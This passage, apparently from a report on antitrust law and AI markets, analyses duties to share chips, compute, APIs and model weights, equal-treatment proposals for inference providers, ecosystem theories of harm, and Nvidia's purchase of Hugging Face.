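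American law also partly answers the problem of proof. In the 2001 Microsoft case, the appeals court asked whether Netscape was a plausible threat when Microsoft acted, and whether Microsoft's conduct was reasonably capable of helping to preserve the Windows monopoly. The government did not have to show that Netscape would have broken that monopoly. Under this approach, a firm that excludes a rival bears the uncertainty about whether the rival would have succeeded. A start-up that sued a phone maker for keeping its AI assistant off the device would still have to prove that the phone maker had monopoly power, but not that the assistant would have won the market.

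## Can a firm be made to share its chips, computing power or models?

A start-up that wants its assistant on another company's phone faces another obstacle, because American courts are much more willing to punish a monopolist for interfering with a rival's dealings with others than for refusing to deal with the rival itself. The best-known exception is the essential facilities doctrine, which lets a court order a firm to share an input that rivals need and cannot duplicate. Several AI inputs might seem to qualify, since few firms make the best chips, own the largest data centres or train the best models.

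### How American courts narrowed the duty to share

The doctrine goes back to *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). Twenty-four railways met at St Louis, and a group of them had bought up the bridges, ferries and yards that a train needed to cross the Mississippi there. The Supreme Court ordered the owners to admit any other railway on equal terms. In *Otter Tail* (1973), it reached a similar result against a single electric utility that carried power over its lines for some customers but refused to carry it for towns that wanted to run their own electricity service.

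Lower courts turned these cases into a test. MCI, a young long-distance telephone company, needed AT&T's local lines to reach its customers, and AT&T would not connect it. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), the federal appeals court in Chicago required a plaintiff to show that:

- a monopolist controls the facility;
- a competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it;
- the monopolist has denied the competitor its use;
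- the monopolist could feasibly provide it.

In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld liability on a different ground. One company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado. For years it sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then cancelled it. The smaller company in effect offered to buy the larger one's lift tickets at full retail price, and the larger one refused. The Court upheld a verdict for the smaller company because a jury could conclude that the larger one was giving up sales now to weaken its rival later.

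The turning point was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the decision that defended monopoly prices. A 1996 statute required Verizon to lease parts of its local telephone network to rivals. Verizon left many of their orders unfilled, which cost it $13 million in regulatory settlements and penalties. A law firm that was a customer of AT&T, one of those rivals, sued Verizon under the Sherman Act and lost. The Court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. In that case, the ski company had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement and withheld something it already sold to the public. By contrast, there was no market for Verizon's network parts until the 1996 statute created one.

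The Court also warned more generally that forced sharing may discourage both the monopolist and the rival from building anything, and that it turns judges into "central planners" who have to fix prices and quantities. It said it had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need to accept or reject it. Shulman, a practising lawyer, asked in *Refusals to Deal* (2010) whether anything was left of this area of law, which had once put strict limits on monopolists.

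Part of the reasoning in *Trinko* does not apply to AI. Two regulators were already penalizing Verizon, so a lawsuit could add little, and the Court accepted that the benefits of antitrust outweigh its drawbacks where no regulation serves the same purpose. No American agency supervises dealings between AI firms in that way. But setting a price is at least as hard for AI as it was in *Trinko*, because AI products change every few months.

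### The European cases

European courts have ordered sharing more often. In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters in Ireland and Britain used their copyright in programme listings to stop a publisher from printing a combined weekly guide. The Court of Justice upheld an order to license the listings because the refusal blocked a new product that viewers wanted. *IMS Health* (2004) concerned a map that divided Germany into 1,860 zones for reporting medicine sales. The Court confirmed that a dominant firm must license intellectual property only in exceptional cases, when the property is indispensable and the refusal blocks a new product, eliminates all competition in a market and has no objective justification.

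*Bronner* (1998) set the test for physical infrastructure. Bronner, the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper, wanted to use the home-delivery network of the country's largest newspaper group. According to Dirkzwager's *Platforms of dominant companies and mandatory interoperability*, a Dutch law firm's commentary, a claimant must show that the refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the claimant, that it has no objective justification, and that access is indispensable. Bronner lost because newspapers could also reach readers by post and through shops. His paper was too small to pay for its own network, but he would have had to show that even a paper as large as his rival's could not have built one profitably.

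In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), usually called *Android Auto*, the Court of Justice of the European Union dropped the indispensability condition for some platforms. In 2018, Enel, an Italian energy company, launched an app for finding and reserving electric-car charging points. Google declined to make the app work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. It first said that only media and messaging apps were compatible, and later cited security and the resources needed to build a new template. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

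Enel already had ways to reach drivers, since it managed over 60 percent of the charging stations available in Italy and drivers could open its app on their phones. The Court of Justice nevertheless held that refusing access can be abusive if the dominant firm built its platform for others to use as well and access would make the app more attractive. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) contrasts this with *Bronner*, where the publisher had built its delivery network for itself. The claimant's continued growth is also not a complete defence. According to the Brussels law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025), an authority need only show that the refusal was capable of causing harm.

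Google could still refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or if it was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to build a template within a reasonable time, and could charge a fee that covered its costs and gave it an appropriate benefit. The Court saw less need to protect investment in such a platform, presumably because its owner already expects to gain from other people's apps. But the rule could make a firm hesitate to open a platform at all. An AI lab can avoid this duty by keeping its best model for its own researchers instead of selling access to it.

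### Nvidia's chips and CUDA

Nvidia sells accelerators mainly to cloud companies and AI labs. Most of these buyers do not compete with Nvidia, and the *MCI* test protects only competitors. A lab could argue that it is a competitor because Nvidia releases some models of its own, but that argument would be weak. A long wait for chips is also not the same as a refusal to sell them.

The largest firms have also shown that they can duplicate the chips. Google has used its own AI chips since 2015 and trained Gemini 3 on them. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's chips, and Amazon opened a cluster for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips. No start-up could match this, but the test under *Bronner* is whether a firm of Nvidia's size could. Google and Amazon had good reason to design chips because Nvidia's were scarce and expensive. They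 would have had less reason if a court had made Nvidia supply its chips at a regulated price, so forced sharing can discourage investment by rivals as well as by the monopolist.

CUDA, the software through which programmers use Nvidia's chips, is a better candidate for mandatory sharing. Developers have been writing code for it since 2007, and that code often needs reworking before it runs well on another company's hardware. AMD makes competing chips and would gain from access. Nvidia lets its customers use CUDA for free, but its licence forbids them to reverse-engineer CUDA's output to translate it for other chips. Even so, AMD offers tools for converting CUDA programs, and Anthropic's use of Google's and Amazon's chips suggests that a determined lab can do without CUDA, so replacing it may be difficult rather than impossible.

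An American court would probably reject AMD's claim, because Nvidia has never supplied CUDA for rival AI chips and so has not ended an arrangement like the one in *Aspen Skiing*. AMD would have a better chance in Europe. Nvidia built CUDA for outside programmers, as Google built Android Auto, although AMD would be asking to replace the hardware under the platform rather than to add an app to it. A closer precedent is the European Commission's 2004 order that Microsoft give makers of rival server software the technical information they needed to work with Windows. The EU's General Court upheld that order in 2007.

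That case also shows how hard such an order is to enforce. The Commission had to decide what Microsoft could charge for the information, though it did not have to ration it, since information does not run out. In 2008 it fined Microsoft €899 million, later cut to €860 million, for charging unreasonable prices until October 2007, more than three years after the original order. In that time, an AI developer might replace its models several times and buy a new generation of chips.

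### Cloud compute

Several companies rent out clusters large enough to train a frontier model, including to their rivals. Google supplies Anthropic. OpenAI, once tied to Microsoft, has signed contracts with Oracle, Google and Amazon. A claimant would struggle to show either that one company controls the facility or that it has refused access.

Customers mostly face a shortage of computing power. In October 2025 Microsoft told investors that it expected to be short of capacity until at least mid-2026, and Moonshot's pause in new subscriptions after it released Kimi K3 suggests the same problem. If every cluster is full, a cloud company that a court orders to serve one lab will have to turn away another customer.

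The court would also have to set a price. Suppose an accelerator costs $2 an hour to provide and rents for $3 during a shortage. If the court ordered a cloud company to supply 10,000 of them to a rival at cost, the rival would save about $88 million a year, and the cloud company would lose the margin that gave it a reason to build more. At $3, the cloud company would still have that reason, but the rival would gain only earlier access. A judge could defend either price, and would have to revisit the choice whenever the market price changed.

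### The ChatGPT users' suit against Microsoft

A contract can restrict a developer's compute even when there are plenty of suppliers. In October 2025, eleven current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in a federal court in California, seeking to represent everyone who had paid for the service. The *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed by their law firm, Bathaee Dunne, alleges that Microsoft required OpenAI to buy computing only from its Azure cloud, then restricted the supply while it prepared its own chatbot, Copilot. It also alleges that OpenAI charged 100 to 200 times as much per token as its competitors in early 2025.

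The subscribers' main evidence is that OpenAI's token prices fell by 80 percent immediately after it began buying compute from Google in June 2025. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by the same percentage that month. The timing fits the subscribers' theory, but competition from DeepSeek and falling costs were also pushing prices down. Subscribers also pay by the month, not by the token. Their monthly price was about $20 both before and after the Google deal, so any overcharge must have taken the form of slower answers, delayed features and weaker models.

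Microsoft asked the court in December 2025 to dismiss the case. It argued that the theory "makes no economic sense", as quoted in MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI move to dismiss US antitrust claims* (2025). Microsoft owned a large stake in OpenAI, so restricting OpenAI's compute would have reduced the value of its own investment. MLex reported that at a hearing in April 2026, Microsoft also argued that the subscribers' injury was indirect and speculative.

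Justice Stevens had made a similar point in *Trinko*. He would have rejected the law firm's claim because its injury followed from AT&T's, and AT&T was better placed to sue. The ChatGPT subscribers could answer that they bought directly from a party to the agreement they challenged. In September 2026, Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to send the dispute to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. If the judge dismissed the claim because the subscribers' injury was too indirect, OpenAI could still bring it, but if the judge found the theory implausible, OpenAI would face the same difficulty.

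Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that the two companies had meanwhile loosened their ties in April 2026. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on those it resells. The subscribers had complained about who could supply the computing power, not about this right to sell the models.

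A successful case against an exclusive contract would avoid many of the problems of forced sharing, because a judge can strike down the exclusivity clause and let the firms agree on a price. The Court in *Trinko* distinguished *Terminal Railroad* for a similar reason, since the railways had acted together and a judge could order them to admit outsiders on equal terms without estimating what a free market would charge.

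### Access to a model through its API

Model APIs fit *Aspen Skiing* better than chips or clouds do. Labs already sell API access to the public at posted prices, and they sometimes cut rivals off. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to Claude that it had given Windsurf, the maker of a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. In August it cut off OpenAI's access, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use.

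Anthropic had been selling to Windsurf voluntarily before it ended the arrangement. But Anthropic said it was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers. When capacity is scarce, a lab loses nothing by refusing one buyer if another will pay the same price, so a court may find no suspicious sacrifice of profit. Windsurf could also offer its users models from other labs. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf collapsed in July, another start-up bought the company, and Anthropic restored its access, all within about six weeks.

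In 2021, at an early stage of the FTC's case against Meta, Judge Boasberg considered Facebook's refusal to give API access to apps that competed with it. He ruled that a general policy of refusing competitors was lawful, but that cutting off a particular app that already had access might not be. However, the cut-offs had happened in 2013, too long before the suit for the FTC to obtain an injunction. A lab that never gives rivals access is therefore legally safer in the United States than one that gives access and later withdraws it.

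European law now gives a rival more help. A lab builds its API for outsiders, so after *Android Auto* a rival might not have to prove that the model is indispensable. The lab would reply that *Android Auto* was about connecting an app to a platform, and that buying a model's output as a component is ordinary supply, to which *Bronner*'s indispensability test still applies. The rival would also have to prove that the lab is dominant, which might be possible against Anthropic in AI coding. The Court of Justice did not list a shortage of chips among the justifications for refusing access, although a shortage might affect how quickly a lab had to comply.

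### Equal treatment for rivals

A lab can harm a rival without refusing it access. It can answer the rival's requests more slowly or give it a new feature three months late. If the lab's model chooses tools on a user's behalf, it can also send the work to the lab's services. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck* (inference is the running of a trained model), argue that a lab which shuts out rivals will usually do so by such means, and that outsiders will struggle to detect it.

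The Neutral Inference proposal applies only to a provider that has become a gatekeeper. Evidence of that status would be that many products depend on the provider's service and would be costly to move, that close substitutes have performed worse for some time, and that the provider has expanded into products that compete with its API customers. Such a provider would have to give outside customers the same quality of service as its own products. It would have to record which tools were available to its model, which the model selected, and whether a commercial deal influenced the selection. It would also have to offer similar terms to similar buyers.

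Auditors would check service quality by sending repeated requests and comparing the results for customers in the same region and price tier. They would measure the slowest answers, using a figure such as the delay that only 5 percent of requests exceed, and flag any gap between customers of more than about 15 percent that lasted a week without a documented reason. They would not need the model's weights or users' private data.

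Suppose the delay is 2.0 seconds for the provider's own assistant and 2.4 seconds for a rival's. The gap is 20 percent, so the auditors flag it. If the provider slows its own assistant to 2.1 seconds, the gap falls to 14 percent and the auditors no longer flag it, yet the rival's customers wait as long as before. A provider can always satisfy a rule of equal treatment by making the better service worse. Competition from other assistants would limit this, but the proposal is meant for markets where it is weak.

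Auditors would also have to judge a provider's reasons for treating customers differently. Besanson and Celani accept that a provider's own product may be faster for legitimate reasons, for example because it runs in the same building as the model. They also allow differences based on cost and risk, so a lab could withhold a hacking tool from customers it had not vetted. But they list safety and capacity among the explanations that make discrimination hard to detect, so auditors would need to know a lot about both.

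The proposal avoids the worst of the pricing problem because the provider still sets its own general price level. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) gives a reason to be careful with prices. It models one developer that supplies two competing firms, each of which pays to adapt the developer's model with its own data. Policies that push the two firms into a price war help consumers only when computing or preparing the data is expensive. Otherwise, thinner margins lead the firms to spend so much less on adapting the model that consumers do not gain overall. Policies that make the firms compete on quality always help consumers, but they raise the developer's profit and lower the two firms' profits. The paper studies competition between customers rather than equal access to the model, so it supports the proposal only indirectly, but it suggests that consumers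 can gain while the firms that buy from a lab do worse.

Besanson and Celani concede that American courts are reluctant to impose broad duties of this kind, and think the EU's Digital Markets Act is a better fit. Periodic audits, with interim measures whenever they detect discrimination, would still need the continuing supervision that the Supreme Court told judges to avoid. Congress could assign that supervision to an agency, or a company could accept it in a settlement. The trigger might not apply to any firm at present. Lindy's reported switch to DeepSeek suggests that some customers can leave fairly easily, though a hospital that has spent a year testing one model might find it much harder.

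### Model weights

Outsiders almost never get access to the weights of a closed model. According to Qian and colleagues, a customer that wants an adapted version uploads its data to the developer's computers, then pays for the adaptation and each use. In the terms of *Trinko*, API access resembles the lift tickets, while the weights resemble Verizon's network parts, which existed "only deep within the bowels of Verizon". An American court would be very unlikely to order a lab to hand over its weights.

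A European claim for access to a lab's weights would have to show that they are indispensable, because the lab trains them for its own use. That would be hard to show while rivals can download an open-weight model about three months behind the frontier, but it would become easier if the leading lab kept its best model private and the gap grew to years. Where intellectual property was involved, the claimant would also need to offer a new product under *IMS Health*. A rival that only wanted to sell a copy of Claude would fail this test, but a company that needed the weights to build something new, such as a medical device that works without an internet connection, might succeed.

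Handing over a model's weights requires no continuing service, but a court would have to set a price for them. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a model and a judge orders it to share the weights with two rivals, each of which pays a third of that cost. This divides the costs equally only if every such project produces a leading model. If only half do, the lab spends an average of $2 billion for each success, and each rival would have to pay $667 million. At the lower price, rivals would do better to wait for another lab to succeed than to try to build a leading model themselves.

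Forcing a lab to share its weights also creates dangers that forced API access does not. A lab that serves a model through its API can watch for misuse and close accounts. A firm that receives the weights can train away the safeguards, and thieves have another place to steal the weights from. If a court later reversed its order, it could not get the copies back.

An American lab could raise this danger as a business justification, or argue under *MCI* that sharing was not feasible. The position in Europe is less clear. The security defence in *Android Auto* covers threats to the platform itself, but a model that helps a stranger build a weapon may be working as designed. In *Hilti* (1991), a nail-gun maker claimed it had shut out rivals' nails because they were unsafe. The EU court held that enforcing product safety was a matter for public authorities, not for a dominant firm acting on its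 own initiative. A lab would therefore have a stronger defence if a government had already ruled that the weights were too dangerous to distribute.

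## Do theories about ecosystems and conglomerates capture what large technology firms do with AI?

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each sell or invest at several layers of the AI stack, and they can use a strong position at one layer to win customers at another without refusing to deal with anyone. An ecosystem theory of harm is the claim that a firm entrenches itself this way, by linking complementary products across markets, whereas a duty to share concerns one input and its owner. Antitrust law already covers many of the methods such a firm might use, though some are much easier to challenge than others.

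### Tying, bundling and defaults

A firm ties two products when it sells one only to buyers who also take the other. Bundling is milder, since the firm sells both separately but charges less for the pair. Either practice can keep out a better product. Suppose a customer values an office-software company's AI assistant at $12 a month and a rival's at $18. If they cost $6 and $10, the customer picks the rival's, which is worth $8 more than its price, compared with $6 more for the company's. If the company includes its assistant in the price of the office suite, the rival's is worth only $6 more than what the customer already has, so the customer won't pay $10 for it.

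To prove illegal tying under *Jefferson Parish* (1984), an American plaintiff has to show that there are two separate products, that the seller has market power in the first, that it forces buyers to take the second, and that the tie affects a substantial amount of commerce. The hard part in AI is proving that there are two products, because an assistant that edits documents could be a feature of the word processor. In the 2001 Microsoft case, the appeals court refused to condemn the tie between Windows and Microsoft's browser without studying its effects, because combining software often helps users. The government then dropped that claim. European enforcers have been more willing to act. In 2025 Microsoft promised the European Commission that it would sell its office suites at a lower price without Teams, its messaging program, and a complaint about an AI assistant could be resolved the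 same way.

Unlike a tie, a default can be changed by the user, though few people do so. Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers, and Judge Mehta treated those contracts as unlawful exclusive dealing. In his remedies ruling of September 2025, he wrote that Google could not use "the same anticompetitive playbook" for generative AI. Slater, as head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, quoted that line in a speech the same month, *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, as proof that existing law can protect AI markets. Mehta barred exclusive contracts for Google's Gemini app but let Google keep paying for default placement. His reasoning also does little to stop a company from making its own assistant the default on its own phones, because there is no contract to strike down.

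### Self-preferencing and input foreclosure

Self-preferencing occurs when a company favours its own products on a platform it runs. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own shopping service above competing ones in search results, and the Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. The Digital Markets Act now bars the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than rivals' services. The United States has no such rule, and under *Trinko* a firm can usually favour itself.

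An AI assistant that chooses tools for its users can favour its maker's own tools, and this is harder to see than on a search page. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that control of the infrastructure beneath AI applications will determine whether oligopolists or entrepreneurs build those applications.

Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* considers how companies that already dominate chips, cloud computing or operating systems might extend that power into AI by foreclosing rivals' access to inputs or customers. American law deals with foreclosure most easily when it would result from a merger. The FTC sued in 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, which licenses chip designs to many of Nvidia's competitors, and Nvidia gave up the $40 billion deal two months later. Without a merger, the plaintiff usually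 has a harder case because American law only narrowly requires companies to deal with their rivals. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) notes that the 2023 merger guidelines describe the risk of foreclosure but that it is not yet clear how courts will treat it.

### Investments that come back as purchases

In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which would run on Nvidia's chips. FTC staff had reported in January 2025 that earlier deals of this kind required AI developers to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud.

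These investments, often called circular, do not harm competition merely because money flows back to the investor. Suppose a chip maker pays $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion in a lab that will buy $20 billion of chips. The extra $2 billion works like a 10 percent discount, and if the lab may buy its chips anywhere, rivals lose nothing. The deal becomes a problem if the lab gets that $2 billion only by buying all its chips from the investor. Suppose also that the lab's software ties it to the investor for most of its work, so it could move only $5 billion of its purchases. A rival bidding for that $5 billion would have to cut its price by 40 percent to make up for the lost $2 billion. An equally efficient rival might not be able to afford that.

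Economists would recognize this as a loyalty rebate paid in an unusual form, and the law on exclusive dealing can address it. Section 3 of the Clayton Act prohibits exclusivity conditions that may substantially lessen competition, but it applies only to goods, so it covers chips, while cloud services fall under the Sherman Act. A plaintiff's main difficulty would be proving an unwritten condition.

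In the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, a former FTC litigator argues that the largest cloud companies are taking controlling stakes in AI firms so that the industry develops in ways that suit their infrastructure. "Controlling" is too strong for the best-known examples. Google and Amazon hold minority stakes in Anthropic, which trains on both companies' chips as well as Nvidia's, so none of its investors has exclusivity.

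A minority stake could still make an investor less keen to compete with the firm it partly owns. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers such stakes, but the EU's merger rules apply only when the buyer gains decisive influence. In *Prevent Big Tech's takeover of genAI*, the Dutch research and campaign group SOMO asks for powers to examine minority holdings and partnerships. Authorities in Germany and Austria already have such powers.

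### From conglomerates to ecosystems

Each method described so far involves something a firm does to a rival or a customer. A stronger claim is that a firm can harm competition just by owning complementary businesses. American courts accepted versions of this claim in the 1960s, when enforcers challenged conglomerate mergers, which join firms that neither compete with nor supply each other.

In *FTC v. Consolidated Foods* (1965), a large food company bought a maker of dried onion and garlic and then pressed its own suppliers to buy from the new subsidiary. The Supreme Court upheld an order to sell the subsidiary. This practice, called reciprocity, resembles an investment that a cloud company makes in return for cloud purchases. The Court went further in *FTC v. Procter & Gamble* (1967). Procter & Gamble sold detergent but no bleach until it bought Clorox, which had nearly half of the American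 household bleach market. The Court objected that Procter's advertising budget and discounts would frighten smaller bleach makers and discourage new ones, and that Procter had been the most likely new entrant.

Chicago School critics found the first objection perverse because the Court had counted a saving, cheaper advertising, against the merger. Enforcers came to agree. The Justice Department's 1982 guidelines kept the concern about losing a likely entrant but dropped the idea that a merger is harmful because it strengthens a leading firm.

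Europe used the theory for longer. General Electric, the leading maker of large jet engines, agreed in 2000 to buy Honeywell, a leading maker of aircraft electronics, for about $42 billion. American enforcers cleared the deal after minor changes. The European Commission blocked it in July 2001, partly because the merged firm could offer a discount on engines and electronics bought together. The two authorities largely agreed that such a discount would lower prices at first, since cheaper engines would increase sales of electronics and one owner would profit from both. The Commission feared that rivals would lose sales, cut their research and eventually leave the market. The Americans thought this harm was too speculative to outweigh the immediate benefit to customers.

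The EU's General Court upheld the prohibition in 2005, but only because the two companies competed directly in a few products. It found that the Commission had not shown that the merged firm would probably offer the bundle. In *Tetra Laval*, decided the same year, the Court of Justice demanded convincing evidence for conglomerate theories because the chain of events from merger to harm is long and uncertain. In AI the chain might be even longer, because the products in a bundle may be replaced before a rival leaves the market.

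The Commission revived the theory as an ecosystem theory in September 2023, when it prohibited Booking from buying eTraveli, a Swedish flight-booking company. Booking already had more than 60 percent of the European market for online hotel agencies. The Commission reasoned that people usually book a flight before a room and often stay on the same website, so flights would bring Booking more hotel customers. More customers would attract more hotels, and rival agencies would find it harder to grow. This reasoning did not depend on Booking tying the products or degrading anyone's access. Booking offered to show travellers competing hotel offers after they bought a flight, but the Commission considered that too limited and too hard to monitor.

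The decision is open to doubt because Britain's competition authority had cleared the same deal a year earlier, and eTraveli already supplied flights to Booking's website under a contract that the prohibition left in place. Booking appealed to the General Court. Unless the EU courts endorse the decision's reasoning, it will be weak support for a similar AI case, especially since they rejected the conglomerate theory in GE/Honeywell.

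The 2023 American guidelines revive a related idea, that a merger may be unlawful if it entrenches or extends a dominant position. But both versions apply only to mergers. Google links its products at least as closely as Booking would have when it adds Gemini to search, email and phones, and it does this without acquiring a company. Companies can also get much of what they want from a start-up without buying it. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three Democratic senators, complained that Nvidia had licensed the technology of Groq, a chip start-up, and hired its chief executive in a deal that avoided the usual merger review. In January of that year, the FTC's chairman had announced that the agency would investigate such arrangements.

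### When does it pay to degrade a rival?

A firm that owns complementary products has an opportunity to harm rivals, but it may have no reason to do so. Suppose a lab earns $6 a month on each user of a rival coding tool built on its API, and $10 on each user of its own coding tool. If it slows its API's responses to the rival and 100 users leave the rival's tool, the lab loses $600 a month. It gains $700 if 70 of those users switch to its own tool, but only $500 if 50 do. The slowdown is profitable only if more than 60 percent of the departing users switch to the lab's tool.

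In April 2026 Besanson turned this trade-off into a formal model, meant to support the Neutral Inference proposal of Besanson and Celani. One provider sells model access to several application makers and competes with them. It first chooses an API price and the quality of service for itself and each rival. The application makers then decide whether to enter, how much to improve their products and what to charge. Giving rivals worse service than itself pays when

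α × m × x × (1 − x + y) > p × r × η/q.

The left side is the value of the users the provider wins, where α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model, m is the provider's margin on its own application, x is its share of users and y is each rival's share. The right side is the API revenue the provider loses, which depends on the API price p, the chance r that a rival stays active, how strongly that chance responds to quality (η), and the quality q that rivals receive. A provider is therefore most tempted when it earns a lot from its own application and little from its API, and its rivals cannot easily leave.

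Besanson extends these theories in three ways. A provider may treat rivals well until they have built their products around its model, then worsen the service until leaving is barely worthwhile. An assistant favours its provider's own tools more as that bias becomes harder for outsiders to observe. A provider may keep an entire class of models for itself and selected partners. Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners. Besanson considers this acceptable because Anthropic published a safety reason, included competitors such as Google and Microsoft, and committed to a route to wider release.

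The paper then ranks four companies and finds that Google and OpenAI have the strongest incentive to discriminate. Microsoft has the means but had recently opened its Copilot products to Anthropic's models. Anthropic has little reason to degrade its API to help its consumer chatbot, since about 80 percent of its revenue came from businesses. It has more reason to do so in coding, where Claude Code competes with tools built on the same API. The paper reports no public evidence that Anthropic had favoured Claude Code.

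Besanson's model does not produce the ranking, though the ranking may be right. Besanson gives Google an α of 0.8 and a margin (m) of 0.40, sets the cost of quality at 1, and reports a gap of about 0.27 between the quality Google gives itself and the quality it gives rivals. In the model, the quality a provider gives itself equals α × m × x × (1 − x). Since x × (1 − x) is never more than 0.25, Google's own quality can be at most 0.08, and the gap cannot be larger than that. Solving the model at the published values gives rivals a quality of about 0.19, so they would get better service than Google's own products. The ranking depends heavily on a score for how many products each company owns, which is not in the formula. Besanson describes the figures as a comparative mapping and several inputs as judgments, but the 0.27 is not reliable even as a rough estimate. Neither is the suggested annual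 harm of $35 billion to $95 billion, which rests on an assumed loss per user.

The assumption of a single supplier matters more for law. If a coding tool can switch from Claude to GPT, a lab that slows it down may lose all of the tool's business, including users who would never have noticed the delay. In the example above, the lab would lose $6,000 a month if a tool with 1,000 users switched suppliers, far more than it could gain from the 100 users who were ready to leave. Besanson acknowledges that software for routing requests between models makes switching easier, but leaves competition between several providers to later work. Since many large customers already use several models, a court would need a version of the analysis that includes this competition. For now, investigators can use Besanson's model mainly to decide what to measure: margins, where departing users go, and how easily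 a rival can change suppliers.

### What integration saves

Integration also removes an extra markup that buyers pay when firms are separate. Suppose an application maker can sell 100 − P units at a price of P dollars, and each unit needs $20 of computing. If an independent lab supplies the model and neither firm has competitors, the lab charges the application maker $60 per unit, and the application maker charges users $80 and sells 20 units. Each firm sets its markup without considering the sales the other loses. A single company that owned both would charge users $60 instead of $80 and sell 40 units, and total profit would rise from $1,200 to $1,600.

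This saving depends on both firms having market power. If many application makers compete, there is hardly a second markup to remove. A lab can also avoid the double markup without a merger by charging a fixed fee plus the cost of use. And a firm that owns both businesses gains a reason to raise the price or lower the quality of what it sells to other application makers. A court has to weigh that effect against the saving, and either can be larger.

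Barnett (2026) argues more broadly for integration in AI, because large platforms can spread their costs over many products and give developers cheaper capital. Developers usually deal with several platforms, which limits the danger of foreclosure. The platforms also compete with each other as ecosystems, while specialists challenge them at single layers. Barnett sees little basis for antitrust intervention at this stage. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, similarly argues that a new chip or an open model can quickly threaten a leading firm at another layer.

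Google's use of its own chips to challenge Nvidia gives this argument some support, since only a very large company could have done that so effectively. But rivalry between ecosystems is less help to a start-up that makes only an assistant, because it has to reach users through phones and software that its competitors own. Four ecosystems could compete fiercely with each other and all still treat the start-up unfairly. Stucke and Ezrachi take seriously both the possibility that AI will disrupt today's largest technology firms and the possibility that it will make a few ecosystems even more powerful.

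### Slater's case for keeping AI open

Gail Slater, a Republican appointee who has since left the Justice Department, takes a position between Barnett and the neo-Brandeisians. In the 2025 speech, she said enforcers should concentrate on conduct that shuts rivals out of the inputs and distribution channels they need. She valued open models because start-ups can build on them without depending on a closed provider. But she said a model is not truly open if a single vendor maintains it alone and uses it to exert unwarranted influence. She compared regulation to a sledgehammer and antitrust to a scalpel, arguing that broad rules made in advance would limit innovation and favour companies that can afford to comply.

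In October 2026, Slater wrote in *Keep AI Open*, an essay for the magazine Commonplace, that for antitrust purposes AI is mostly another technology in need of "quiet, nerdy analysis on a case-by-case basis", and that the law should preserve the conditions for progress without picking winners. Her example of a danger, quoted in Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026), is a dominant cloud provider that favours its own AI products through prices, access to compute, bundling or technical integration. Existing law covers some of this, but a cloud provider that gives its own lab first access to new chips is probably within its rights in the United States. Case-by-case analysis is of limited use if *Trinko* has put most of this conduct beyond the reach of antitrust law.

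### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open-weight models publish them, for $12.93 billion. According to Nvidia, more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. The two companies' products are complements, since people who download models need chips to run them. Stanciuc (2026) calculates in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that the price was about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million.

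Nvidia must therefore expect to earn its return elsewhere. A 10 percent return on the price would be about $1.3 billion a year. Even if all of Hugging Face's revenue were profit, Nvidia would need about $1.1 billion more, which it could earn on about $1.5 billion of extra chip sales at a gross margin of 75 percent. Those extra sales would be less than 1 percent of its yearly total. They could come from helping open models to spread, which would be good for almost everybody, or from steering developers away from other companies' chips. We can't tell from the price which of these Nvidia intends.

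In the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to every model builder and continue to support different clouds and chips, and that users would not need Nvidia's hardware. The promise about models is easy to believe because more models of any kind increase demand for chips, but neutrality between chips goes against Nvidia's interest. Huang did not say how long the promise would last or who would enforce it, and he did not mention search rankings or default settings. Fortune (2026) describes the industry's main worry as subtle influence in favour of Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia could exert such influence without breaking its promise.

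The Justice Department has been asking whether acquiring Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI. Reuters reported this in October, citing two unnamed people, and CNBC separately confirmed that there was an inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). An inquiry is an early step and may not lead to a lawsuit. Hess (2026) adds in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* that it runs alongside a years-long investigation of Nvidia's wider practices.

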